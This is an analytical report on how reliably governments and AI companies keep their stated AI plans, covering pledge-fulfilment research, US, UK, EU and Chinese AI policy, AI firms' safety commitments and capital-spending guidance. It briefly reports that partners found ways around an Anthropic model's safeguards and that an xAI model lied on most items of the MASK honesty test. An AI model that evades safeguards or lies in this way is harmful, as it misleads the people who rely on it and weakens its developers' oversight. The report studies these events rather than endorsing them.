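The draft covers 18,743 pledges made before 54 governments took office. Parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled 59 percent of theirs.

| Pledges | At least partly fulfilled |
|---|---|
| All governing parties | 59% |
| British single-party governments, 1974–97 | 86% |
| Swedish single-party minority governments, 1994–2006 | 87% |
| Swedish coalition, 2006–10 | 68% |
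| Governing parties' pledges to leave something unchanged | 89% |
| German opposition parties | 45% |

The figure for American presidents' parties was a little over 60 percent. Leaving out the pledges to change nothing lowers the overall rate from 59 to 56 percent.

The German opposition figure is the closest one here to a base rate. Opposition parties had no ministers, yet almost half of their pledges were at least partly fulfilled, because governing parties had often promised something similar or because any government would have done what they pledged. A forecaster therefore shouldn't attribute the whole 59 percent to the promises themselves.

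Thomson and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences, a party in a majority coalition had 66 percent lower odds of fulfilling a pledge than a party governing alone with a majority. (Their draft's text gives 76 percent, but its odds ratio of 0.34 implies 66.) If a party governing alone had an 80 percent chance of keeping a pledge, the same party in a coalition would have about a 58 percent chance. Within coalitions, the prime minister's party was more likely than its partners to fulfil its pledges, and a pledge was more likely to be fulfilled if another governing party had made a similar one. Holding the relevant ministry made no clear difference, and for parties governing alone, neither did lacking a parliamentary majority.

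Each extra percentage point of average economic growth raised the odds that a promise was kept by about 12 percent, which would turn a 59 percent chance into about 62 percent. This effect is less certain because it disappeared in a separate analysis of single-party governments and was only borderline significant among coalitions. Governments that lasted longer also kept more promises, and the study left out those that lasted under a year, so its rates are probably slightly too high.

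Parties evidently don't fully allow for these obstacles when writing their manifestos. If they did, they would promise less before a likely coalition or a recession, and the rates would be about equal. An ambitious pledge gives a party something to trade away in coalition talks and reassures its keenest supporters. Republican platforms in the United States have regularly promised a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which would need majorities the party had no prospect of winning. In Manski's terms, parties set a low probability threshold for pledging some policies.

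### Why people expect broken promises

In 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises. Yet Thomson and colleagues report that people can often judge accurately whether a specific promise was kept. This difference may arise partly because voters and researchers have different promises in mind.

*Which Promises Actually Matter?* (2021) used a survey experiment to measure how central voters considered each promise in the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto, then gave the central ones more weight. It reports that this lowered the party's score for keeping its promises by 21 percentage points. Promises about the European Union counted for seven times as much as before, and miscellaneous administrative ones for less than half as much. The manifesto was written in the middle of Brexit, so the 21-point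 drop isn't a correction to apply elsewhere. But the result does show how a government can keep most of its promises while breaking the ones voters consider central.

The coding also doesn't record why a party broke its word. Before the 2022 election, the Australian Labor Party promised to keep tax cuts that parliament had already passed. In January 2024 it reduced the cuts for high earners and gave more to everyone else, and the prime minister blamed price rises after the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. A coder would record a broken pledge, but a forecaster would also want to know whether Labor would have kept the cuts if prices had been stable. *Promises Made, Promises Kept?* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) argues that such episodes result less from lying than from the limits a global economy places on governments, and gives the example of German leaders whose green plans ran into debt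 rules, energy prices and lobbying.

The 59 percent figure also applies only to parties that have won. Before an election, a party might have an even chance of entering government and an 80 percent chance of keeping a given promise if it does. If its rivals would have a 20 percent chance of enacting the same policy, the policy's overall chance of being enacted is 50 percent. National AI strategies often run past the next election, so the same calculation applies to them.

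### The United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks on AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked 13 that were due by the end of March 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 by June. However, GAO had chosen tasks with clear deliverables, and it checked whether agencies had completed them, not whether they had met the deadlines. One of the 13, a framework for approving AI tools in secure cloud systems, wasn't final until 27 June.

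President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, according to GAO. The cause was a change of government. The form of the reversal, if not its timing, was predictable because the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the order. Someone who gave each party an even chance of winning in November 2024 should have given the order roughly an even chance of remaining in force through the winter, however diligently agencies were carrying it out.

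The new administration published its own AI Action Plan in July 2025. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked 103 recommendations against public evidence as of 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

After a year, the administration had delivered 59 percent of its 103 actions, counting partial results as pledge researchers do. Leaving out the 33 actions that nobody could verify raises the figure to 87 percent, while counting only completed actions out of all 103 lowers it to 7 percent. The total is also debatable, since GovCIO's *One Year Later* counts more than 90 actions.

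Agencies did best on tasks they could finish by issuing a document. The Department of Commerce had received 78 applications to its AI export programme but had not named any selected packages. The Department of Energy had selected federal sites for data centres, but none was complete. Building takes longer than a year, so some of these items may still be in progress.

The administration also departed from its plan when circumstances changed. One of the plan's main aims was to export American AI, but in June 2026 the government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners found ways around its safeguards. By July, according to MLex, the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had departed from the plan and unsettled markets.

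#### Chip exports

American policy on exporting AI chips changed direction several times under the same president:

| Date | What the government did |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden officials issued a rule limiting chip exports worldwide, days before leaving office |
| April 2025 | Trump officials halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier limits |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department said it would rescind and replace the Biden rule, and stopped enforcing it |
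| July 2025 | The government allowed H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | A new rule set conditions for licensed sales of certain chips to China |
| February–March 2026 | Commerce sent a replacement for the Biden rule to the White House for review, then withdrew it |
| November 2026 | Commerce rescinded the Biden rule and tightened controls on chips and computing power abroad |

*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes the reversal on the H20, which took three months. A January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, capped a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of its shipments to American customers.

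The May 2025 announcement is the clearest declared intention in the series. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) notes that it came two days before the rule was due to take effect. Commerce promised a formal notice but took 18 months to publish one. Pillsbury reports that in the meantime Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the press release was a rule. Exporters were also unsure which older restrictions still applied. In May 2026 Commerce had to tell them that selling advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China still required a licence, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

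The replacement also differed from the one Commerce had described. In its 2025 agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the department planned a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. Data centres abroad that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese firms need licences too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that exporters had expected some of the rule's changes but not others. A scorer who checked only whether Commerce "rescinded and replaced" the rule would count the promise as kept, but someone who had used the promise to predict easier exports to Malaysia would have been wrong.

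New circumstances explain part of this turn. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. In *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, a former Commerce official called the chief executive a key advocate of selling chips to China and said the revelations had cast doubt on the case for those sales.

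Control over the decision had also shifted inside the government. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that issued the rule, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Asked about the two departments' disagreement over China, Trump said, "They both are acceptable but they are different views." When a president accepts either policy, a forecaster needs to know which department will prevail, and a statement from one of them reveals little about that. Days later the treasury secretary, whose department had pushed for the new rule, said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). His statement already gave forecasters a reason to doubt that the November rule was the start of a general tightening.

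### The United Kingdom

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour won the election that July, and the new government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative programme, that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation on the most powerful models.

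Parliament passed the deepfake offence in 2025. By January 2026 the government had still not introduced a bill on powerful models. The same party made both promises and had the same parliamentary majority for each, so neither a change of government nor a lack of votes explains the difference.

Circumstances had changed, because the new American administration opposed strict AI rules and Britain wanted good relations and investment. The government's priorities also seem to have changed, since in January 2025 it adopted a 50-point AI Opportunities Action Plan centred on growth. The two causes are hard to separate because Labour's public statements don't show whether it would have legislated under an American president less opposed to AI rules.

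A year later, in a self-assessed progress report on its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the UK government said it had met 38 of the plan's 50 commitments. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) pointed out that these included only half of the recommendations on regulation.

How far a government is into its term gives some help in predicting what happens to the missing bill. Canadian governments became much less likely to fulfil a pledge if they had not done so by the middle of their term. Labour's full term would reach its midpoint around January 2027, so if the bill is still missing then, a forecaster should lower their estimate of its chances, even if ministers still say they intend to legislate.

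### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, a law that came into force in August 2024, gave each group of duties its own starting date.

| Duties | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on some uses of AI | February 2025 | Began on time |
| Rules for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Began on time, though a code of practice due in May came out in July |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
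| Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following detailed technical standards, which weren't ready. The Commission first proposed starting the rules a set time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were available, with the two later dates as a backstop. This was state-based guidance with a time limit. Parliament and the member governments wanted fixed dates, and their negotiators agreed on them the following spring.

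The late standards were a new circumstance that outsiders could follow. The bodies writing them had already missed their original deadline of April 2025, so anyone watching their work could have doubted the August 2026 date well before the Commission did so publicly. But the proposal also relaxed some duties that didn't depend on the standards, at a time when European leaders were worried about falling behind the United States and China. The Commission's president had also proposed the AI Act, so relaxing these duties looks like a change of priorities by people who stayed in office.

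### China

China's State Council, its central government, published a plan in July 2017 with targets for three dates. The plan measured the "core" AI industry by its annual output:

| Target year | Standing in the world | Core industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan |
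| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan |

The output targets can be tested, but the result depends on whose definition of the core industry is used. For 2020, the market research firm iResearch put it at 151 billion yuan, just above the target, while a government research institute's estimate for the AI industry was about twice as high. Chinese officials put the industry at over 700 billion yuan in 2024 and expected more than 1.2 trillion for 2025. By those figures, China easily beat its 2025 target and reached its 2030 target five years early. The one-year increase is so large that officials may have widened the definition.

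Beating a target by this much is weak evidence that the plan caused the growth. AI industries also grew quickly in countries without such a plan, and nobody in 2017 could have foreseen the demand that followed ChatGPT. Most of the targets for China's standing in the world would fail the pledge researchers' test, because two fair-minded people could disagree about whether China had become the main centre of innovation.

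The plan also called for an initial system of AI laws and regulations by 2025. China issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. A comprehensive AI law appeared in the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. A change of government can't be the reason, because the same leadership was in power throughout. The government gave no detailed public explanation, but it may have decided that narrower rules were enough or that a broad law would slow the industry.

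### Where a plan is written down

These cases involve only four governments, too few to estimate a failure rate. But they show that whether a government keeps to a plan depends heavily on what it has to do to abandon it.

| Form | Example | What it takes to drop the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Law | EU AI Act | Agreement between the European Parliament and member governments |
| Regulation | Biden's chip rule | A formal rescission, or a decision not to enforce it |
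| Executive order | Biden's AI order | A president's signature |
| Manifesto | Britain's AI bill | Nothing, as ministers can keep putting it off |
| Strategy paper | The American, British and Chinese plans | Nothing |

The AI Act's dates moved, but the Commission had to ask for the change publicly and nine months ahead, which gave forecasters time to adjust. Biden's chip rule also had legal force, but the government did not enforce it, and AsiaOne reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips meanwhile went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. A forecaster should therefore ask who enforces a rule and whether that enforcer still wants to.

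Budget announcements need the same care, because the money may not have been spent. The National Science Foundation has announced a $380 million investment in a network of automated laboratories that fits the Action Plan. The Department of Energy has announced about $1.9 billion for power grid upgrades, but this is a call for applications, and nobody has yet spent the money on new lines. The Wilson Center found much less evidence of spending than of announced programmes.

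Elections are an unusual cause of changes in plans because everyone knows roughly when they will come, and the people who might take over publish their intentions beforehand. Forecasters can read the opposition's manifesto alongside the government's strategy and weight each by its party's chance of winning. This would have worked well for Biden's executive order, but it would not have helped with the British bill, the European delay or the later changes in American chip policy, because the people who revised those plans were already in office.

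## AI companies' safety commitments, audited and amended

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the promises AI companies had made to Biden's White House stayed in place. Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and help people recognise AI-generated images. The White House set no penalty for breaking these promises and created no system for checking whether companies kept them.

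### What the White House scores measure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. They looked for evidence on each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

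| | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, the highest scorer | 83% |
| Average of the 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple, the lowest scorer | 13% |
| Average for the security of model weights | 17% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting them. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over half the maximum score.

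A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, which is different from finding a breach. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may guard its model weights well but say little about it, since describing its defences could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, and Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date. Researchers could check some of the vanished emissions targets against disclosed emissions, but nobody outside a company can check its insider-threat programme that way.

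A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a promise changed what a company did, either. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety industry group, took the top six places. They might have done and published much of this work without promising anything, and the study had no comparison group of companies that never signed. Some of the promises were also hard to break, such as a general commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams".

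Following individual commitments from their wording to their outcome is more informative. A company can keep a commitment, breach it while it is in force, amend it through the company's own established procedure, or drop it, leaving nothing equivalent in place.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safeguards required for their level.

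Much of the document reads like a firm commitment. Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it expected its main near-term promises to be "difficult, binding constraints". In a footnote, it added that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, described the policy as one the company was "unilaterally adopting" and the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

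But the same document allowed the board to change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental, though it could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

The company went on to change the policy often:

| Version | Changes that affected the pledge |
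|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the pledge, but allowed weaker safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Moved regular testing from every three months to every six |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Ended the promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop |
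| 3.0, February 2026 | Ended the unilateral pledge to pause |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Made clear that Anthropic could still choose to pause where its remaining commitments don't require it |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research, which decides which models the remaining promises to delay cover |

The clause about rivals in version 2.0 nearly reversed the 2023 footnote. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that the extra risk from its own models would be small in such a case, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The summary at the start of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) did not mention this change and still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

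Anthropic broke some of the smaller rules in its policy. Its review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026) lists four shortfalls, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these had posed minimal risk. The new six-month interval made late tests less likely, partly because it was a looser requirement.

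Anthropic also kept an important promise in May 2025. It decided it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model would not help novices produce chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led its rewriting, thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse for such weapons without something like the policy. He is judging his own employer, but the written promise seems to have changed what the company did.

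### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. The stronger measures, such as security that could stop most state-backed thieves, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals. It will grade itself against those goals but does not regard them as hard commitments.

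A promise to delay survives in two situations, both of which concern models able to speed up AI research dramatically:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them.

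Neither covers a close race with at least one careless rival, the situation that most worries people who want companies to pause.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes the change as a reversal of the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals had none. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

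Anthropic's main reason for changing the policy is that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. Less careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it made the change in anticipation.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains why he had pushed for the change for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought its models could well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without stopping development, potentially for years. He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced a pause. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic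 to make unreasonable calls.

That pressure should concern anyone who uses such a pledge in a forecast. The disadvantages of pausing put pressure on the tests that were supposed to trigger a pause, much as Australia's 2024 date may have influenced the inflation forecasts behind it. On 10 February 2026 the company published a report on the sabotage risks of its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. It said the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its safety policy, which removed that threshold.

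### Was it a broken promise?

Karnofsky argues that pausing voluntarily was never a core goal of these policies. He helped develop the idea for them in 2023 with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In its first post on the subject, METR suggested an escape clause for cases where others raced ahead. Karnofsky hoped the policies would push companies to improve their safeguards and give regulators something to build on. He accepts that people easily got the impression that a company was binding itself in advance, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

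Karnofsky's critics say that Anthropic itself gave the impression that its policy was binding. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. Another writes that people made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists commitments that Anthropic abandoned, including the one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

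Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive on closer reading. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. But they already thought a pause was unlikely, and they would rather the company say honestly what it will do than make a pledge it would not keep.

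The critics are right that the 2023 wording invited people to rely on the commitment, because Anthropic called it unilateral and notable and rejected its rivals' behaviour as an excuse. Karnofsky is right that the text always allowed amendments, but the critics object more to what Anthropic changed than to how. By Owens's standard, the policy was something between an announced plan and a promise. For scoring, the unilateral pledge counts as dropped, because the amendment followed the procedure but removed what the pledge had committed Anthropic to do.

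The change is harder to place among the pump firm's five histories. Anthropic lacked the means to meet its future security standards without stopping, and the regulation its policy was meant to encourage had not come, though Karnofsky says this was not news by 2026. Karnofsky was also a new participant, having joined full-time in January 2025. The two remaining promises to delay suggest that the company still wants the safeguards but has changed its reaction function, so its decisions now openly depend on what its rivals do.

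### Disputes over what the rules required

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "High" in cybersecurity capability. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a charge by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it conceded that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

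According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also act on its own over long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability. Safeguards that depend on it may therefore never apply. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two outside commentators, read the text and found no ambiguity. The commitment is best recorded as disputed, because no independent body had the authority to decide what it meant before the model came out.

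Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February 2026, Google updated its Deep Think reasoning mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to Deep Think, then said that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

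xAI had given itself a numerical limit, which left less room for argument. In August 2025 it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Unless the policy contained that exception, this was a breach. The company then released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49 percent. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but only a rate of lying would put it just below the limit.)

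Laws have begun to turn some of these promises into duties. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic met this requirement with a separate, thinner document rather than its Responsible Scaling Policy. She sees this as minimising its obligations. The legal document is also useful to forecasters because it shows which promises the company was willing to let a regulator enforce.

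### From barring military work to seeking it

Several AI companies have dropped their broad bans on military uses. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, and in February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts Anthropic with these three as companies that once banned military applications and gradually reversed that position between 2024 and 2026.

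Anthropic kept narrower limits, which covered autonomous weapons and surveillance within the United States. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its model, the company refused and lost the contract. That costly signal was better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than any policy document.

The narrow limits also allow many military uses. Reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. Someone who remembered only that Anthropic had limits on military use could have badly misjudged what those limits ruled out.

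### Who grades the companies, and how

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. It gathered public documents, test results and survey answers on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades. The individual grades are confidential.

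| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The graders include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Robert Trager of Oxford and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several graders share its concerns. Four companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use the models.

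The panel graded each company's whole safety effort rather than its follow-through, which is why Anthropic came first a few months after dropping its best-known pledge. DeepSeek has no published framework, so it could get an F there without breaking a promise. The index's most relevant finding for forecasting is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. When four competitors move the same way within a couple of years, they are probably responding to a common shock or to one another, so their changes are not four independent tests of corporate sincerity.

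### What would have predicted the changes

| Commitment | Outcome | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards when needed | Kept, though it narrowed the standard that month | Large effort, but no pause |
| Anthropic: tests every three months | Breached by three days, then amended | Rushed testing |
| Anthropic: define the next level's tests in advance | Amended to a general promise to review its thresholds | Added complexity, in its view |
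| Anthropic: pause if safeguards aren't ready | Dropped | Possibly years of development |
| Anthropic: launch ambitious security research in 2026 | Kept within weeks | Staff and money |
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed | Extra safeguards or a later release |
| xAI: no model that lies over half the time | Apparently breached | Holding back a new model |
| Four companies: no military uses | Dropped | Defence contracts |
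| Anthropic: no autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance | Kept in its dispute with the Pentagon | A defence contract |
| Anthropic: sabotage risk reports for models well beyond Claude Opus 4.5 | Kept for Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing and publishing a report |

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for changing safety commitments, and it explains the general direction of the changes. It is less useful for explaining which commitments they keep, because Anthropic faced the same rivals when it kept its ASL-3 promise as when it dropped its pause commitment.

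The sacrifice a promise requires is a better predictor of whether a company will keep it. Companies mostly kept promises that took staff time and money, and dropped those that threatened years of work or a whole line of business. The sacrifice has to be measured when the company must act, because it can grow after the promise is made. Anthropic gave up little by pledging in 2023 to pause, since its models were well below the threshold, but it stood to lose more as they approached it, much as in Kydland and Prescott's time inconsistency. The Pentagon contract is an exception, so a forecaster can't assume that a company will always choose money over its promises.

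Vague wording is a better sign that people will dispute whether a company broke a commitment than that the company will abandon it. OpenAI's unclear text led to such a dispute, while xAI's precise limit lasted a week and Anthropic's fairly clear pledge lasted 29 months. Precise wording makes a breach easier to see but doesn't prevent one unless someone enforces the commitment.

The clause about rivals was the most useful public warning. Anyone who compared the October 2024 version with the September 2023 one could have seen, 16 months before Anthropic dropped the pledge, that the company no longer ruled out lowering its safeguards because of its rivals' behaviour. But a forecaster who took the clause literally would have waited for a rival to cross a threshold without protections, and Anthropic acted before it saw that happen. The clause showed what worried the company, and the amendment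 procedure let it act on that at any time.

Some people predicted the outcome. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher quotes them. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said after the change that he had never had the faintest confidence in Anthropic's policy, as quoted in the LessWrong version of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A reader there asked where he had called it empty beforehand. The question is fair, because a forecast counts for more when someone can find a dated record of it. Even Hermle and Leicht's forecast did not say when the policies would be discarded, and it would have been wrong about the ASL-3 safeguards.

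None of this shows how often companies break their promises, since the Midas Project looks for violations and the other cases are included because they made news. Wang and colleagues' list would be a better starting point because it covers every White House commitment for every signatory, and somebody could score it again each year.

In new statements, Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed having the option to slow or pause the most advanced development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these statements depend on developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms they can all verify. No company has offered to go first or defined what would start or end the pause. Whether these companies pause therefore depends mainly on whether governments reach an agreement,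 and a forecaster should estimate the chance of that first.

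## AI companies' spending, product and research plans

Besides safety policies, AI companies publish plans for what they will spend, build, sell and discover. Outsiders can check many of these plans more easily than a safety promise, because listed companies report their spending every quarter and satellites can photograph a building site.

### Capital spending has outrun the guidance

In February 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to invest about $75 billion that year (Fortune, 2025), but it spent $91.4 billion (Fortune, 2026). Meta planned to spend $60 to $65 billion (Meta, 2025) and spent $72.2 billion (Meta, 2026).

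Amazon told investors in February 2025 that its latest quarterly spending, $26.3 billion, was a fair guide to the rest of the year. That implied about $105 billion for the year, but Amazon spent roughly $130 billion. Microsoft's forecast is harder to check because it covered only AI data centres, while its reported capital spending covered more. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it was on track to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June, and its total capital spending for that year came to about $88 billion.

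The plans were too low, but they were much better than assuming that spending would stay the same:

| Billion dollars | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025 | Spent in 2025 | Error of the plan | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 52.5 | 75 | 91.4 | 16.4 | 38.9 |
| Meta | 39.2 | 62.5 (midpoint) | 72.2 | 9.7 | 33.0 |

The same thing seems to be happening in 2026. Charles Fitzgerald, who tracks these companies' spending in a newsletter, collected their guidance at three points in the year. This is how it changed between January and October, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*:

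| Plan for 2026, billion dollars | January | October | Rise in the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 10% |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 11% |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 12% |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 | Up to 21% |

A forecaster could have adjusted the January plans for the previous year's overrun, as economists do with Australian firms' investment plans. This gives $144 billion for Meta, near the top of its October range, and $219 billion for Alphabet, well above its range. Even when one year's overrun correctly predicts the direction of the next, it is a poor guide to the size.

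The October plans may be too high. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, so to reach its range it needs to spend at least another $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 41 percent more than in the third. Its October 2025 guidance had implied a fourth-quarter rise of at most 13 percent. If Meta's spending grows by 12 percent, as it did in the third quarter, the year will end at about $125 billion, the middle of the January range. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter and needs to spend $63 to 73 billion in the fourth, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

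The companies know which deliveries are due before the end of the year, so a simple extrapolation may miss a planned surge. But deliveries can also be delayed. Microsoft cut its October figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in providing capacity, not because its intentions had changed.

It isn't clear why the early plans were too low. Demand for computing may have surprised the companies, or they may have started with cautious figures to avoid alarming shareholders. Either way, all four benefited from the same boom in demand, so their overruns are closer to one observation than to four independent ones.

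Capital spending also leaves out part of what the companies have agreed to pay for. Meta has a 20 percent stake in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. A company can therefore meet its spending guidance by moving a project to another company's accounts.

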